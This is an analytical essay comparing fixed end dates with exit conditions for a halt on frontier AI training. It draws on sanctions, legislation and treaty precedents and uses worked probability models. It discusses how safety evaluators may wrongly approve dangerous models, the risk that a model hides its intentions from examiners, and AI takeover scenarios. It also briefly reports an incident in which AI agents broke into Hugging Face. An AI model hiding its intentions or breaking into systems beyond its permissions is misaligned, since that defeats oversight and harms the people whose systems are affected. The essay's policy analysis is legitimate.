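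Most of the Council opposed the idea. The United States, which was drafting the resolution to extend the panel, offered smaller concessions. One was a statement that the Council was prepared to review by 30 April 2025 whether the sanctions were still appropriate. Another would have kept the panel's midterm report confidential. On 28 March, thirteen members voted for the extension, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. The panel's mandate ended on 30 April, but states were still legally obliged to enforce the sanctions, as Davenport reported in *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* (2024).

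Russia and China had a principled complaint as well as an interest in the outcome. China's representative told the Council that sanctions should not be "set in stone or be indefinite", and both countries argued that the sanctions on North Korea had failed to achieve their purpose while hurting ordinary people there. This is essentially the objection to the reverse veto. But the American representative said Russia voted as it did because the panel had begun to report on Russia's own violations. South Korea's representative compared the vote to "destroying a CCTV to avoid being caught red-handed". Both statements are in the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*.

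An AI treaty could fail in the same way. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would probably each hold a reverse veto, which would protect the limits on training. But if the inspectors needed a new mandate or budget each year, a government hiding a large training run could refuse to renew them. The halt would legally continue, but nobody could check whether anyone was obeying it.

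### Who has to prove that a condition is met

A condition-based halt can end without a repeal if someone certifies that its exit condition is met. The law also determines what happens if the certifier does not act. Suppose a company may resume training once its methods for controlling a stronger model are good enough. One version of the law requires a signed certificate from a public evaluator, so the halt continues if the evaluator is slow, short of staff or unsure. Another version sets the same condition but lets the company file its evidence and resume after 60 days unless the evaluator objects. Under that version, the company can go ahead if the evaluator is slow or unsure.

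The number of signatures matters too. Suppose three evaluators work independently, and each would approve a safe model with probability 0.9 and a dangerous one with probability 0.1.

| Rule | Safe model passes | Dangerous model passes |
|---|---|---|
| All three must approve | 0.729 | 0.001 |
| Approval from any one is enough | 0.999 | 0.271 |

If all three evaluators must approve, more than a quarter of safe models stay on hold. If one approval is enough, more than a quarter of dangerous models get through, and companies would soon learn which evaluator was the most lenient. Real evaluators often make similar mistakes because they use similar tests, so the two rules would produce more similar results, as they do when veto players always agree.

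The law must also say how much proof is enough. The 2023 letter called for systems to be safe beyond a reasonable doubt, but a legislature could settle for "more likely than not". The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin. If nobody can show whether a model is safe, the halt continues when the company has to prove safety and ends when an agency has to prove danger. Two people who agree about the evidence could therefore still disagree about lifting the halt, because they disagree about who should lose when the evidence is inconclusive.

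Kysar (2019), in *Dynamic Legislation*, recommends laws that adjust themselves when an outside measure reaches a level that legislators chose in advance. Some American unemployment benefits, for example, depend on a state's unemployment rate. Deadlock can't stop the adjustment, since nobody has to vote on it or judge whether it is due. Kysar admits that these laws are often hard to design because drafters need so much information at the start, and thinks they have most potential where a numerical index is available. AI developers have no accepted index of how controllable a model is, so for now a person or a committee would have to judge it.

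### What people do before the date

Oh points out that the effect of a temporary law depends partly on whether sophisticated actors expect its renewal. A company that expects a halt to lapse on 31 December can spend the year preparing for 1 January. It can order chips, collect data, settle the design of its next model and test its ideas on models small enough to be legal. On 1 January it could start a larger training run than the one the halt had prevented. Lifland estimates the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay at only a few days, which suggests how much lost time a company might recover this way.

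How much a company prepares to restart depends on how likely the halt is to end. Suppose being ready on the first day costs *C*, is worth *B* if the halt ends, and is worth nothing if it continues. Preparing pays if the probability that the halt ends, multiplied by *B*, exceeds *C*. In the example with three veto players, who each favor continuing the halt with probability 0.7, a halt with an end date lapses with probability 0.657, so preparing pays if readiness is worth at least 1.5 times its cost. An open-ended halt ends with probability 0.027, so readiness would have to be worth about 37 times its cost. The real difference would be smaller, because companies can use idle chips to run their existing products in the meantime. Still, an end date gives every competitor the same day to aim for, and they might all restart at once.

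Under a condition-based halt, a company has more reason to spend that money on meeting the condition, if it thinks it can. A company that could resume by proving its model controllable would hire people to work on control. If the condition depends on something outside the company's influence, such as strong public support for superintelligence, the company might instead lobby for repeal or move its research abroad.

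Preparation can also make renewal harder. A company that has filled a data centre with chips for January loses more from each month of extension than one that has bought nothing, so it will lobby harder against extending the pause. Some effects of a pause could help safety, however. *After the sunset*, a paper on expired laws, argues that a temporary law can influence behaviour even after it ends. For example, a lab that had built a good testing team during a pause might keep it.

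As the date approaches, the people whose votes are needed can ask for concessions. Anyone who would be happy to see the halt lapse has a strong bargaining position, since they lose nothing by refusing to vote for renewal. Russia was in that position over the North Korea panel, and American concessions didn't change its vote. Someone who needs the law has much less leverage. In late 2005, parts of the Patriot Act, the American surveillance law passed after the September 11 attacks, were about to expire. The White House wanted to keep them, yet it threatened to veto a short extension to make the Senate accept its preferred bill. Senators refused and offered three months for further talks. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group that disliked the bill, wrote that they had called the president's bluff. Congress then passed shorter extensions and renewed most of the provisions in March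 2006.

Kysar calls such deadlines "games of chicken". Before a vote to renew an AI halt, a wavering senator could ask for a higher limit on training runs, an exemption for the military, or a favour unrelated to AI. Supporters with a week left would find it hard to refuse, and after several renewals the halt might restrain very little. If the halt were open-ended, the companies would have to make concessions instead. They might accept outside audits or strict licensing to win over the last few legislators they needed for repeal.

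## Does a date or a condition come closer to the right moment to resume?

A pause can end too early, while stronger AI is still dangerous, or too late, after companies could have built it safely. Ending too early risks a catastrophe, while ending too late delays new medicines and other benefits and gives countries outside the pause time to catch up. Lengthening a fixed pause makes the first error less likely and the second more likely. A condition could make both less likely, but only if someone can tell when stronger AI has become safe to build.

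### A worked example

Suppose researchers will learn to build stronger AI safely after 2, 5, 10 or 20 years, and each is equally likely. A five-year pause would then end too early in half the cases, three years late in a quarter, and on time in a quarter.

| Length of pause | Chance of resuming too early | Average unnecessary halt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 75% | None |
| 5 years | 50% | 0.75 years |
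| 10 years | 25% | 3.25 years |
| 20 years | 0% | 10.75 years |

Now suppose that companies may resume only when independent evaluators approve, and that the evaluators run a single test in year three. There is a three in four chance that resuming is still dangerous then. If *f* is the probability that the evaluators miss the danger and approve anyway, then

chance of resuming too early = 0.75 × *f*

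This reaches the five-year pause's 50 per cent only if *f* is two-thirds, so evaluators could miss the danger more often than they notice it and still do better than the date.

But companies that failed in year three would ask for another test in year four, and each new test is another chance for a mistake. If the evaluators test every year, always approve when it is safe, and make each mistake independently of the others, the chance of an early restart is

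¼ × [3 − (1 − *f*)² − (1 − *f*)⁷ − (1 − *f*)¹⁷]

The exponents are the numbers of tests held while resuming is still dangerous: 2 if safety takes 5 years, 7 if it takes 10, and 17 if it takes 20. Companies resume too early about 25 per cent of the time if *f* is 5 per cent, and about 39 per cent of the time if *f* is 10 per cent. The condition does as badly as the five-year pause once *f* reaches about 17 per cent. Real evaluators would often repeat the same mistake or correct judgement, so yearly tests would be less risky than these figures suggest. Still, a drafter should probably limit how often companies can apply to resume.

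The governments involved might also never agree that the condition is met. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of such a stalemate, which would keep companies stopped for 50 years longer than necessary. With yearly tests and *f* at 5 per cent, the chance of an early restart falls to about 20 per cent, but the average unnecessary halt rises to about 10 years.

To compare this with the five-year pause, let *E* be the harm from an early restart, measured in years of unnecessary halt. The expected losses are

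five-year pause: 0.5*E* + 0.75

condition-based halt: 0.196*E* + 10.2

The condition is better if an early restart would be worse than about 31 years of unnecessary halt. If the chance of stalemate doubles to 40 per cent, the threshold rises to about 55 years. Anyone who thinks an early restart could kill everyone would consider it far worse than 55 years of unnecessary halt, while someone who expects damage that society could repair might consider it less bad than 31.

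The example assumes that nobody renews the five-year pause. Legislators who saw that AI was still dangerous might renew it, which would make restarting too early less likely. The pause would then depend on a condition, but that condition would be whether its supporters had enough votes to extend it.

### How long is it worth waiting?

The example also assumes that AI becomes safe on a particular day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom instead treats the risk as falling gradually and asks when further waiting stops being worthwhile. In his simplest timing model, people can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, because medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Waiting makes a catastrophe less likely, but people die of ordinary causes in the meantime.

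Let *p* be the probability that superintelligence would kill everyone if developers launched it today, and *r* the rate at which safety research reduces that risk. Let *m₀* be the yearly death rate now (1/40) and *m₁* the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The wait that gives people alive today the most expected years of life is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m₀* + *r*) / (*m₀* − *m₁*)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero. The formula gives these results:

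| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

When safety research is very slow, waiting usually achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. When it is very fast, researchers soon finish most of the work, so a short wait is enough. The longest waits are justified when the initial risk is high and progress is slow or moderate. Nobody knows the initial risk or the rate of progress for real AI systems, so a legislator choosing an end date could easily be wrong by a decade.

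Bostrom's more detailed model adds safety tests. A system with a 20 per cent chance of causing catastrophe has a 20 per cent chance of failing each test, and a system with a 99 per cent chance of causing catastrophe almost always fails. Developers launch early after good results and keep working after bad ones, which Bostrom says "does something no fixed delay can do". Even these crude tests improve the expected outcome, although they can barely distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. He adds that tests help only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

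Bostrom's argument is a good one for responding to evidence, but it gives weaker support to a condition-based halt on training. He would move quickly until developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, then pause before deploying it fully, because researchers can learn most from the real system. In many of his scenarios, that pause lasts months or a few years. He also counts only the interests of people alive today, and his earlier work found that very long delays could be worthwhile for someone who also cares about all future generations. He doubts that governments could write sensible safety criteria precisely enough, though he thinks such rules might in theory be better than an outright ban.

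### Finke's comparison of end dates and conditions

Finke compared several designs for relaxing a treaty that caps the computation used for training. He assumed that NATO's members and China had signed it, that some other states could still develop frontier AI, and that no signatory could shut down another's chips. He graded each design on four criteria. Accuracy means the limits relax when the risks have fallen, even if companies try to game the rules. Verifiability means everyone can tell when the risks have fallen. Preservation of sovereignty means states keep enough freedom to change their minds, and precedent means earlier treaties have used the design successfully.

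| What relaxes or ends the limits? | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing specified | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| A single worldwide AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| No recent incidents of harm from AI | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
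| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions written later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Preparedness includes safety research and society's ability to cope with AI's effects, such as cyberattacks and job losses. Finke gave it a low grade for precedent because no treaty he surveyed names a finding that would end the whole agreement.

He rates a fixed time limit low on accuracy mainly because companies expecting it to lapse would use the time to prepare for a faster restart. That concern is fair, but the worked example suggests a more basic reason. Even if companies prepared nothing, a date chosen years in advance would match the right moment only by luck.

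With the four criteria weighted equally, and high worth 3 points, medium 2 and low 1, a fixed time limit scores 9 and progress in preparedness scores 8. But Finke ranks accuracy as most important, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. If the criteria are weighted 4, 3, 2 and 1 in that order, preparedness leads by 23 to 19.

That ranking depends on how worried governments are. Finke assumes governments would fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and points out that many leading AI figures in the United States and China have signed a statement comparing the risks. But governments would have to sign the treaty, and they may be less worried than researchers. By Finke's reasoning, less worried governments would care more about verifiability, precedent and keeping their freedom, so they might prefer an end date.

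The high grade for accuracy is also for a condition that nobody has written yet. Finke discusses an expert council, mathematical proofs that a system is safe, and a complete explanation of how a model produces its answers, but does not recommend any particular test. One of his examples shows how a test can mislead. Testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If a treaty had required only the first result, governments would have relaxed the limits before discovering the weakness.

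Finke therefore recommends setting the conditions later. The treaty would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society. If the signatories could not agree on conditions by then, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A state could also withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

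Finke takes the idea of writing the details later from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. Its members first committed to research, then agreed binding limits on harmful chemicals two years later. He would impose limits on AI from the start, because AI is developing quickly, and leave only the exit conditions until later. Researchers could then see how the limits affected safety work before anyone settled the conditions. This is a sensible use of five years if the organisation starts promptly and has enough expertise.

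Finke is less convincing when he argues that letting the signatories reject the conditions would prevent ones that were too strict or too lax. It would probably prevent overly strict conditions, but a government that wanted to resume could reject every proposal, refuse an extension and wait for the treaty to end. More cautious governments might then accept lax conditions to keep some limits in place. Finke suggests that a smaller group of signatories could approve the conditions instead, but this would help only if the group excluded the government that wanted to resume.

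Finke bases the four-month notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If a state outside the treaty acquired enough chips to catch up, Finke wants the signatories to be able to restart before it finished building. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a departing state would have to wait 12 months. Finke's shorter period protects signatories against outsiders, but it also weakens their commitment to each other, because a state that could point to an extraordinary event would be bound for only four months rather than five years.

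### Can anyone judge safety well enough yet?

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes the ability to restrain AI development from the ability to evaluate its risks. Governments need only the ability to restrain development to enforce a pause with an end date, but they must also be able to evaluate the risks to end a condition-based pause at the right time.

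In August 2026, the AI Futures Project post *How to pace the US frontier* described risk-based limits as probably the best system in the long run. Several independent groups, with access similar to an employee's, would estimate how much danger each company was creating. Each company would make a safety case, a documented argument that its systems are safe enough, and would have to stay below a maximum level of risk. The post's example of a maximum was a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month.

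That is an enormous risk by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours. If three AI companies each ran a 1 per cent monthly risk for 18 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be about 42 per cent. The AI Futures Project chose the 1 per cent figure for a scenario in which racing at full speed carried a 75 per cent risk of an AI takeover. In that scenario, the United States could reduce the risk to about 40 per cent while staying ahead of China.

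AI Futures Project preferred risk limits to caps on computing power because they would slow companies most when AI was most dangerous. A constant cap adds most of its delay earlier, when the systems are weaker. A risk limit would also reward a company for choosing a safer but less efficient design. But the group also warned that assessors might be incompetent, that companies would press them for favourable estimates, and that a government could use subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked.

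By the end of November, the group was more pessimistic. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argued that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. With so much money at stake, auditors would probably approve dangerous models, and companies would continue with official approval. In the worked example, this would mean a high value of *f*.

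Westover also compared waiting for a model to fail its safety case to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find that the brakes are weaker than expected. Thieves could also steal a company's methods before it deployed anything dangerous. These objections apply to a system in which companies continue until an auditor stops them. They have less force against a condition-based halt, where companies have already stopped and need approval to restart, although the worry about bad approvals applies to both systems.

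A bad judgement can matter even when the evidence is unclear. Irving (2026) observed in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that companies seldom act on ambiguous evidence. He was discussing promises to pause if rivals did the same, but a similar problem could arise with safety cases. If the evidence were unclear, a company that was still training would probably continue.

Westover wants to keep conditions. For now, he would accept simple rules, such as forbidding companies to use models less than six months old for AI research, while researchers develop a science of risk assessment. He would then seek an international ban that lasted until people knew how to build powerful AI safely. Lifland takes a similar view. He thinks officials can't avoid contested judgements when they block particular models, but he would still rather give them that power than let companies judge themselves.

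A simple limit could allow time to develop better tests. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimated that limiting AI developers to using 15 per cent of their computing power to make models more capable, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI-driven progress, by about a year. They think this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

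### Would a condition-based halt ever end?

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that a pause could last for decades if it ends only when someone makes a convincing case that a powerful model is safe, and nobody can. He put the probability of an "indefinite pause" at between 10 and 50 per cent. He defined this as legal restrictions that have no fixed, predictable expiry date and delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years compared with having no restrictions.

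Barnett's main reason was that a model might hide its intentions even when researchers examined it closely. He doubted that companies could provide proof of safety within decades if the law required it. Waiting could also make restarting harder. Chips and training methods would keep improving during the pause, so the first companies to resume might make a sudden leap. Governments that foresaw this might keep postponing the restart.

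He did not think that calling a pause temporary would keep it from becoming permanent. Germany's government suspended some nuclear power for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the measure became part of a permanent phase-out. Regulators could also create a ban in practice by steadily tightening the rules.

But Barnett's estimate also counts halts that last the right amount of time. In the worked example, safety takes 20 years in a quarter of the cases, and a 20-year halt would then be exactly right. Under his definition, it would still be an indefinite pause if nobody had set the end date in advance. Whether the halt was a mistake also depends on how dangerous AI remained. In 2023 Barnett thought the evidence for catastrophe was too abstract to justify such a halt. Westover now thinks there is enough evidence that developing AI at full speed is unsafe, and cites the July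 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Barnett also feared that enforcing a pause for decades would require a global police state, because advanced AI would eventually become cheap enough for almost anyone to train. One reader replied that people and governments would almost certainly end the pause before accepting totalitarian rule. If so, enforcement problems would be more likely to cause an early restart than an endless halt. Manheim's proposal to relax the rules for particular kinds of AI would also make a long halt less harmful.

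Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, rejects the worry that a pause would never end. She thinks people would be unlikely to forget about such a valuable technology, and that stopping too little would be far worse than stopping too much. She compares the opposite view to refusing to let someone put out a fire on your body for fear of never getting warm again.

Some supporters, however, want a very long halt. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) described plans for a global pause that would ideally last decades, and that governments might strengthen so that it could last indefinitely. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous forum writer wolajacy (2026) thinks that even a short pause could become a long one by accident. Wolajacy argues that AI progress depends on investors' enthusiasm and would be hard to restart once they had moved their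 money elsewhere. That would delay AI even if the law had a strict end date.

Bostrom suggests how officials could keep postponing a restart without ever deciding to stop for good. The danger of launching superintelligence is immediate, while many of the benefits come later, so each time the planned day arrived, they or their successors might prefer to wait a little longer. He thinks competition would usually prevent this, but worries about an international body with broad discretion over timing. A worldwide halt with no written exit condition would give its governing body that kind of discretion. A specific condition would at least oblige officials who refused a restart to explain what was still missing.

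## Does a time limit make a halt easier to agree to?

An opponent of a halt loses less from a five-year halt than from one with no end date, and gets a second chance to defeat it. Gersen's comparison of political effort relied on the same idea, that a temporary law usually takes less effort to pass the first time. But supporters also gain less from a temporary halt, so an end date could lose some of their votes while winning some from opponents.

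### Temporary bills in Congress

Fagan and Bilgel (2015), in *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, tested whether a time limit makes a bill more likely to pass, using 1,025 randomly chosen bills from the 110th US Congress (2007 to 2009). About 31 per cent of the bills had a time limit. Of those, 13 per cent passed, compared with 5 per cent of the permanent bills.

Sponsors choose which bills to limit, so that gap may not show how much an end date helps. It understates the effect if sponsors mostly add end dates to bills in trouble, and overstates it if they mostly add them to routine extensions of popular programmes. Fagan and Bilgel therefore needed something that influences whether a legislator includes a sunset clause but does not otherwise affect the bill's chances, and they used the number of children each legislator had. They estimated two linked equations, one for whether a bill has a sunset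 clause and one for whether it becomes law. On average, a sunset clause raised the chance of passage by 60 per cent. For the bills that already had one, the effect was about 20 per cent.

If these are relative increases, a permanent bill with a 5 per cent chance of passing would have an 8 per cent chance with an end date. That increase would be useful to a sponsor, but it is much smaller than the raw gap suggests. The number of children is also a questionable tool, because legislators with large families may differ in age, seniority or party, and any of these could affect whether their bills pass. In *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation*, the summary of his thesis, Fagan found only "qualified support" for his theory in the same number of bills.

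### An experiment on opponents

Figures on whether laws pass do not show whose minds an end date changes. For *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, Underhill and Ayres (2022) recruited 1,639 American adults through a website for small paid tasks. Each participant read about one of six proposed laws, chosen at random, and rated their support for it on a seven-point scale.

| Aim of the law | Liberal version | Neutral version | Conservative version |
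|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the health of people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poorer Americans | Expand benefits and admit some undocumented migrants | Give members more information about their benefits | Require many members to work or volunteer |
| Reduce deaths from drug overdoses | Legalise places where people can inject drugs with medical help present | Train people who respond to overdoses | Increase criminal penalties for possession |

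Some participants read a version of the law with no end date. Others read that it would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it. A third group read that it would expire after five years unless the health department certified that it had worked.

Neither kind of sunset clause changed support overall. Both raised support for the conservative laws, partly because liberals became more willing to accept them, but conservatives did not become more willing to accept the liberal laws. Underhill and Ayres also found that sunset clauses made no difference to support among all participants who disagreed with the politics of the law they had read. This was the most direct test of the claim that opponents prefer a temporary measure, and the result did not support it. Participants did understand the safeguard, since they thought an end date made Congress less likely to keep a law that did not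 work. Liberals seemed slightly less keen on liberal laws that would expire.

The difference between liberals and conservatives is less certain than the overall result. Underhill and Ayres chose the sample size for the whole group, and only 556 participants were conservatives, so they could have missed a small effect among conservatives. They also ran many comparisons without correcting for results that look significant by chance. Both aims mattered more to liberals, who may have wanted something done about overdoses even if they disliked the method.

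Fagan and Bilgel's result could still be right. A sponsor in Congress needs a few more votes, not a higher average rating, and an end date that doesn't sway most people might still win over two senators. Legislators can also bargain over the length of the term, which the participants could not do. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an end date won't make a halt popular than that it won't help one pass. AI does not divide Americans neatly by party, and the clauses had no effect on support for the politically neutral laws.

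### The proposed moratorium on state AI laws

In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium that would have stopped US states from regulating AI while leaving companies free to build it. The House narrowly passed a ten-year version in May as part of President Trump's budget bill, according to CFO Dive. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* lists opponents including state legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors.

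Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator who opposed the moratorium, negotiated a compromise with its main Senate backer, Ted Cruz. The deal would have cut the term to five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's images and likenesses, as Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. News of the deal came out on 30 June, and by the end of that day Blackburn had abandoned it and was sponsoring an amendment to delete the moratorium, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). Early the next morning the Senate passed her amendment 99 to 1, as Hendrix (2025) reported in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*.

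The lopsided vote is weak evidence about the five-year version, because the deal had already collapsed. Blackburn's reasons are more informative. She called the provision "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most", according to Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025), and warned that technology companies could exploit children and artists until Congress passed a federal law to protect them. She objected to what would happen during the moratorium, and shortening it to five years would not change what could happen in those years.

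How much an end date is worth to an opponent depends on when the harm falls. Suppose a halt costs a company the same amount each year, and let δ again be the weight that people give today to a cost that falls due in a year. A halt of *k* years then imposes this share of the loss from a permanent one:

1 − δ*ᵏ*

If δ is 0.95, a five-year halt costs the company 23 per cent as much as a permanent one and a ten-year halt costs 40 per cent as much, so halving the term is a real concession. But a company that expects rivals to win the market within a few years cares far less about the years after that. If its δ is 0.5, the two halts cost it 97 and 99.9 per cent as much as a permanent one, so it would oppose both almost equally strongly. Many AI developers probably think more like the second company, so only a very short halt would seem much better to them than a permanent one.

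### Why states sign treaties with end dates

Treaty negotiators use end dates more often than not. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos has argued since *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) that they do so because they cannot predict who will gain most. States may refuse to sign a treaty that they agree would benefit them all, because they might end up with a poor share of the benefits. A fixed term lets them see how the treaty works and then renegotiate.

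For example, suppose a treaty gives two countries benefits worth 100 units in total every five years. One country will get 80 and the other 20, but neither knows which it will be. Without the treaty, each would get 30. If they sign for five years, they can then renegotiate to get 50 each, at a one-time cost of 10 each. Over 20 years, each country would receive:

| Choice | If the treaty favours it | If the treaty favours the other | Average |
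|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Sign a permanent treaty | 320 | 80 | 200 |
| Sign for five years, then renegotiate | 220 | 160 | 190 |

The permanent treaty has the best average, but a cautious government might reject it because of the even chance of ending up worse off than if it had stayed out. With the five-year treaty, both countries are sure to gain, but they give up 10 units on average for that certainty. If renegotiating took 60 units from each, however, the unlucky country would end up with 110 and would have done better to stay out. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, derived the general result that states use finite terms more when they are more uncertain and more averse to risk, and less when such terms are more burdensome.

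Renegotiation helps only if the countries have learned how the agreement has affected them. Koremenos uses "noise" to mean variation in outcomes that the agreement did not cause, and more noise makes a short agreement less valuable. For example, a country's AI industry might shrink because of a treaty or because investors had lost interest. If the countries could correctly identify the disadvantaged one from the first five years' results only 55 per cent of the time, the new terms would compensate the wrong country almost as often as the right one.

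By the end of a time-limited AI halt, governments could have a fairly good idea of the economic harm it had done but little idea of its benefits. They would see lost sales and delayed products within a year or two. But if no catastrophe happened, they could not easily tell whether the halt had prevented one or whether none had been coming.

### What the treaty data show

Koremenos tested her theory on 234 agreements drawn at random from the United Nations' treaty collection. She reports in *What's Left Out and Why?* (2012) that 103 concern economics, 43 the environment, 41 human rights and 47 security. One team of researchers judged what problems the states had faced, and another recorded each treaty's terms, so that neither team's judgements would influence the other's.

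*Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) classed 60 per cent of the agreements it examined as highly uncertain. An agreement qualified if outside events could greatly change how the gains were divided, or if nobody could be confident how it would work in practice. In 1974, for example, Denmark and Sweden agreed to reduce pollution in the strait between them without knowing how much there was or how much the water could absorb (Koremenos, *The Continent of International Law*, 2009 working paper). An AI treaty would surely also qualify as highly uncertain.

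More than half of the agreements sampled in Koremenos's 2016 book, *The Continent of International Law*, have a finite term. The share is over 80 per cent for economic agreements and just over half for environmental ones. Finite terms were more common where uncertainty was high, as her theory predicts. But the sample includes only agreements that states concluded, so it can't show how many failed talks an end date would have saved.

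Koremenos's favourite example is the 1962 International Coffee Agreement, which set export quotas for each country to raise and steady the price of coffee. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares of the market, while African producers were growing quickly and wanted room to expand. Koremenos argues that these countries could never have agreed on permanent quotas but could accept quotas for a few years. Governments changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent between the first agreement and the last. She also thinks the United States would probably have refused to join an agreement with no end date, since it disliked interfering in markets and took part mainly to keep Latin American countries on its side in the Cold War.

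A cap on AI training would cause a similar quarrel, because it would tend to freeze the current ranking of countries. The leading country would be happy to make the cap permanent, while a country that was catching up would want to renegotiate it later. A series of short agreements could let both sign. Koremenos adds that states sometimes accept permanent treaties because the wording is so vague that they hardly have to change anything. She says the coffee agreements arguably demanded more of their members than the permanent treaty against racial discrimination did. A government might likewise accept either a strict five-year cap on training or a permanent but vague ban on superintelligence.

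End dates may also speed up negotiations. Fearon (1998) argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that the longer states expect a deal to last, the harder they bargain over its terms and the longer they may hold out. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015) found in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* that agreements with no end date took twice as long to negotiate as short-term ones. If AI is advancing quickly, a treaty that takes two years to negotiate could be worth much more than a stronger one that takes four.

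Copelovitch and Putnam (2014) reanalysed Koremenos's data in *Design in Context* and challenged her explanation. She had left out whether the states already had agreements with each other. States with earlier agreements were more likely to set time limits, and less likely to include exit clauses or let a third party settle disputes. Earlier agreements also changed how much uncertainty mattered. Partners who have reached several agreements can reasonably expect to reach another when the current one expires, so an end date worries them less.

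This makes the other findings harder to apply to AI. States that know each other well would probably negotiate faster however long the agreement was meant to last, so existing ties might explain part of the difference that Bearce and colleagues found. The United States and China have never had a treaty limiting AI development, so they have no record of renewing one. Each might see an end date as the day the other plans to start racing again.

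### Why the Non-Proliferation Treaty first lasted 25 years

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the closest of these cases to an AI halt, because its negotiators also had to restrict a dangerous technology that was changing quickly. Under the treaty, which took effect in 1970, most members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The superpowers wanted it to be permanent. According to Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation*, the first American draft, in 1965, had no end date, and the Soviet draft of 1967 specified "unlimited duration".

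America's allies in Europe objected. A West German official feared that the treaty would stop his country's industry from keeping up with modern technology. The Swiss government could hardly imagine a permanent commitment in a field developing so fast, and did not want to be bound if the nuclear powers failed to limit their own weapons. Italy's representative said that an "iron corset" imposed on future generations might burst.

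American officials had hoped that a conference to review the treaty after five years would satisfy the doubters, but it did not. Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically, except for states that gave six months' notice of leaving. The Soviet Union refused to make leaving so easy. The superpowers settled on 25 years, roughly as long as the nuclear age had lasted by then. Germany would have preferred five to ten, and Tanzania complained that developing countries would be stuck with backward technology for a quarter of a century, but Italy voted for the final draft.

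The end date clearly helped to answer the allies' objections, though nobody can know whether they would eventually have signed without it. It was weaker than an ordinary sunset clause. After 25 years, a majority of members would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods, and ending it was not a listed option. This let the allies reconsider the treaty on a set date without the superpowers having to accept a date on which everyone would be free to build bombs. In 1995 the members made the treaty permanent.

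### When a lapse could be irreversible

When a coffee agreement lapsed, exporters could lose money and then negotiate a new one. Koremenos's model depends on states being able to renegotiate, using what they learned from one term to improve the next. If an AI halt lapsed and a company built a system that nobody could control, there might be no next term. Even without a catastrophe, a company that trained a stronger model during the lapse would still know how to build it after the halt resumed. A gap of a few days while diplomats finished negotiating would matter much less, since large training runs take weeks or months.

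A halt that is easier to pass may therefore give less protection. In the earlier example of three veto players who each favour a halt with probability 0.7, an open-ended halt is 2.8 times as likely to survive its first vote as one with an end date. If the danger outlasts the first term, a halt with an end date would have to be 2.8 times as likely to pass to give the same chance of protection afterwards. Temporary bills were 2.6 times as likely to pass in Fagan and Bilgel's sample, but their estimate of the true effect, read as a relative increase, is only 1.6 times. That would be just enough to match the open-ended halt if the players voted as a bloc half the time.

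This calculation leaves out the years before a temporary halt would first expire. A temporary halt does better in those years because it is more likely to be adopted. Someone who thinks researchers need only three years to make AI safe should therefore accept a five-year limit if it wins votes, but the same limit would mean giving up a great deal for someone who expects the work to take 20 years, as Yudkowsky might.

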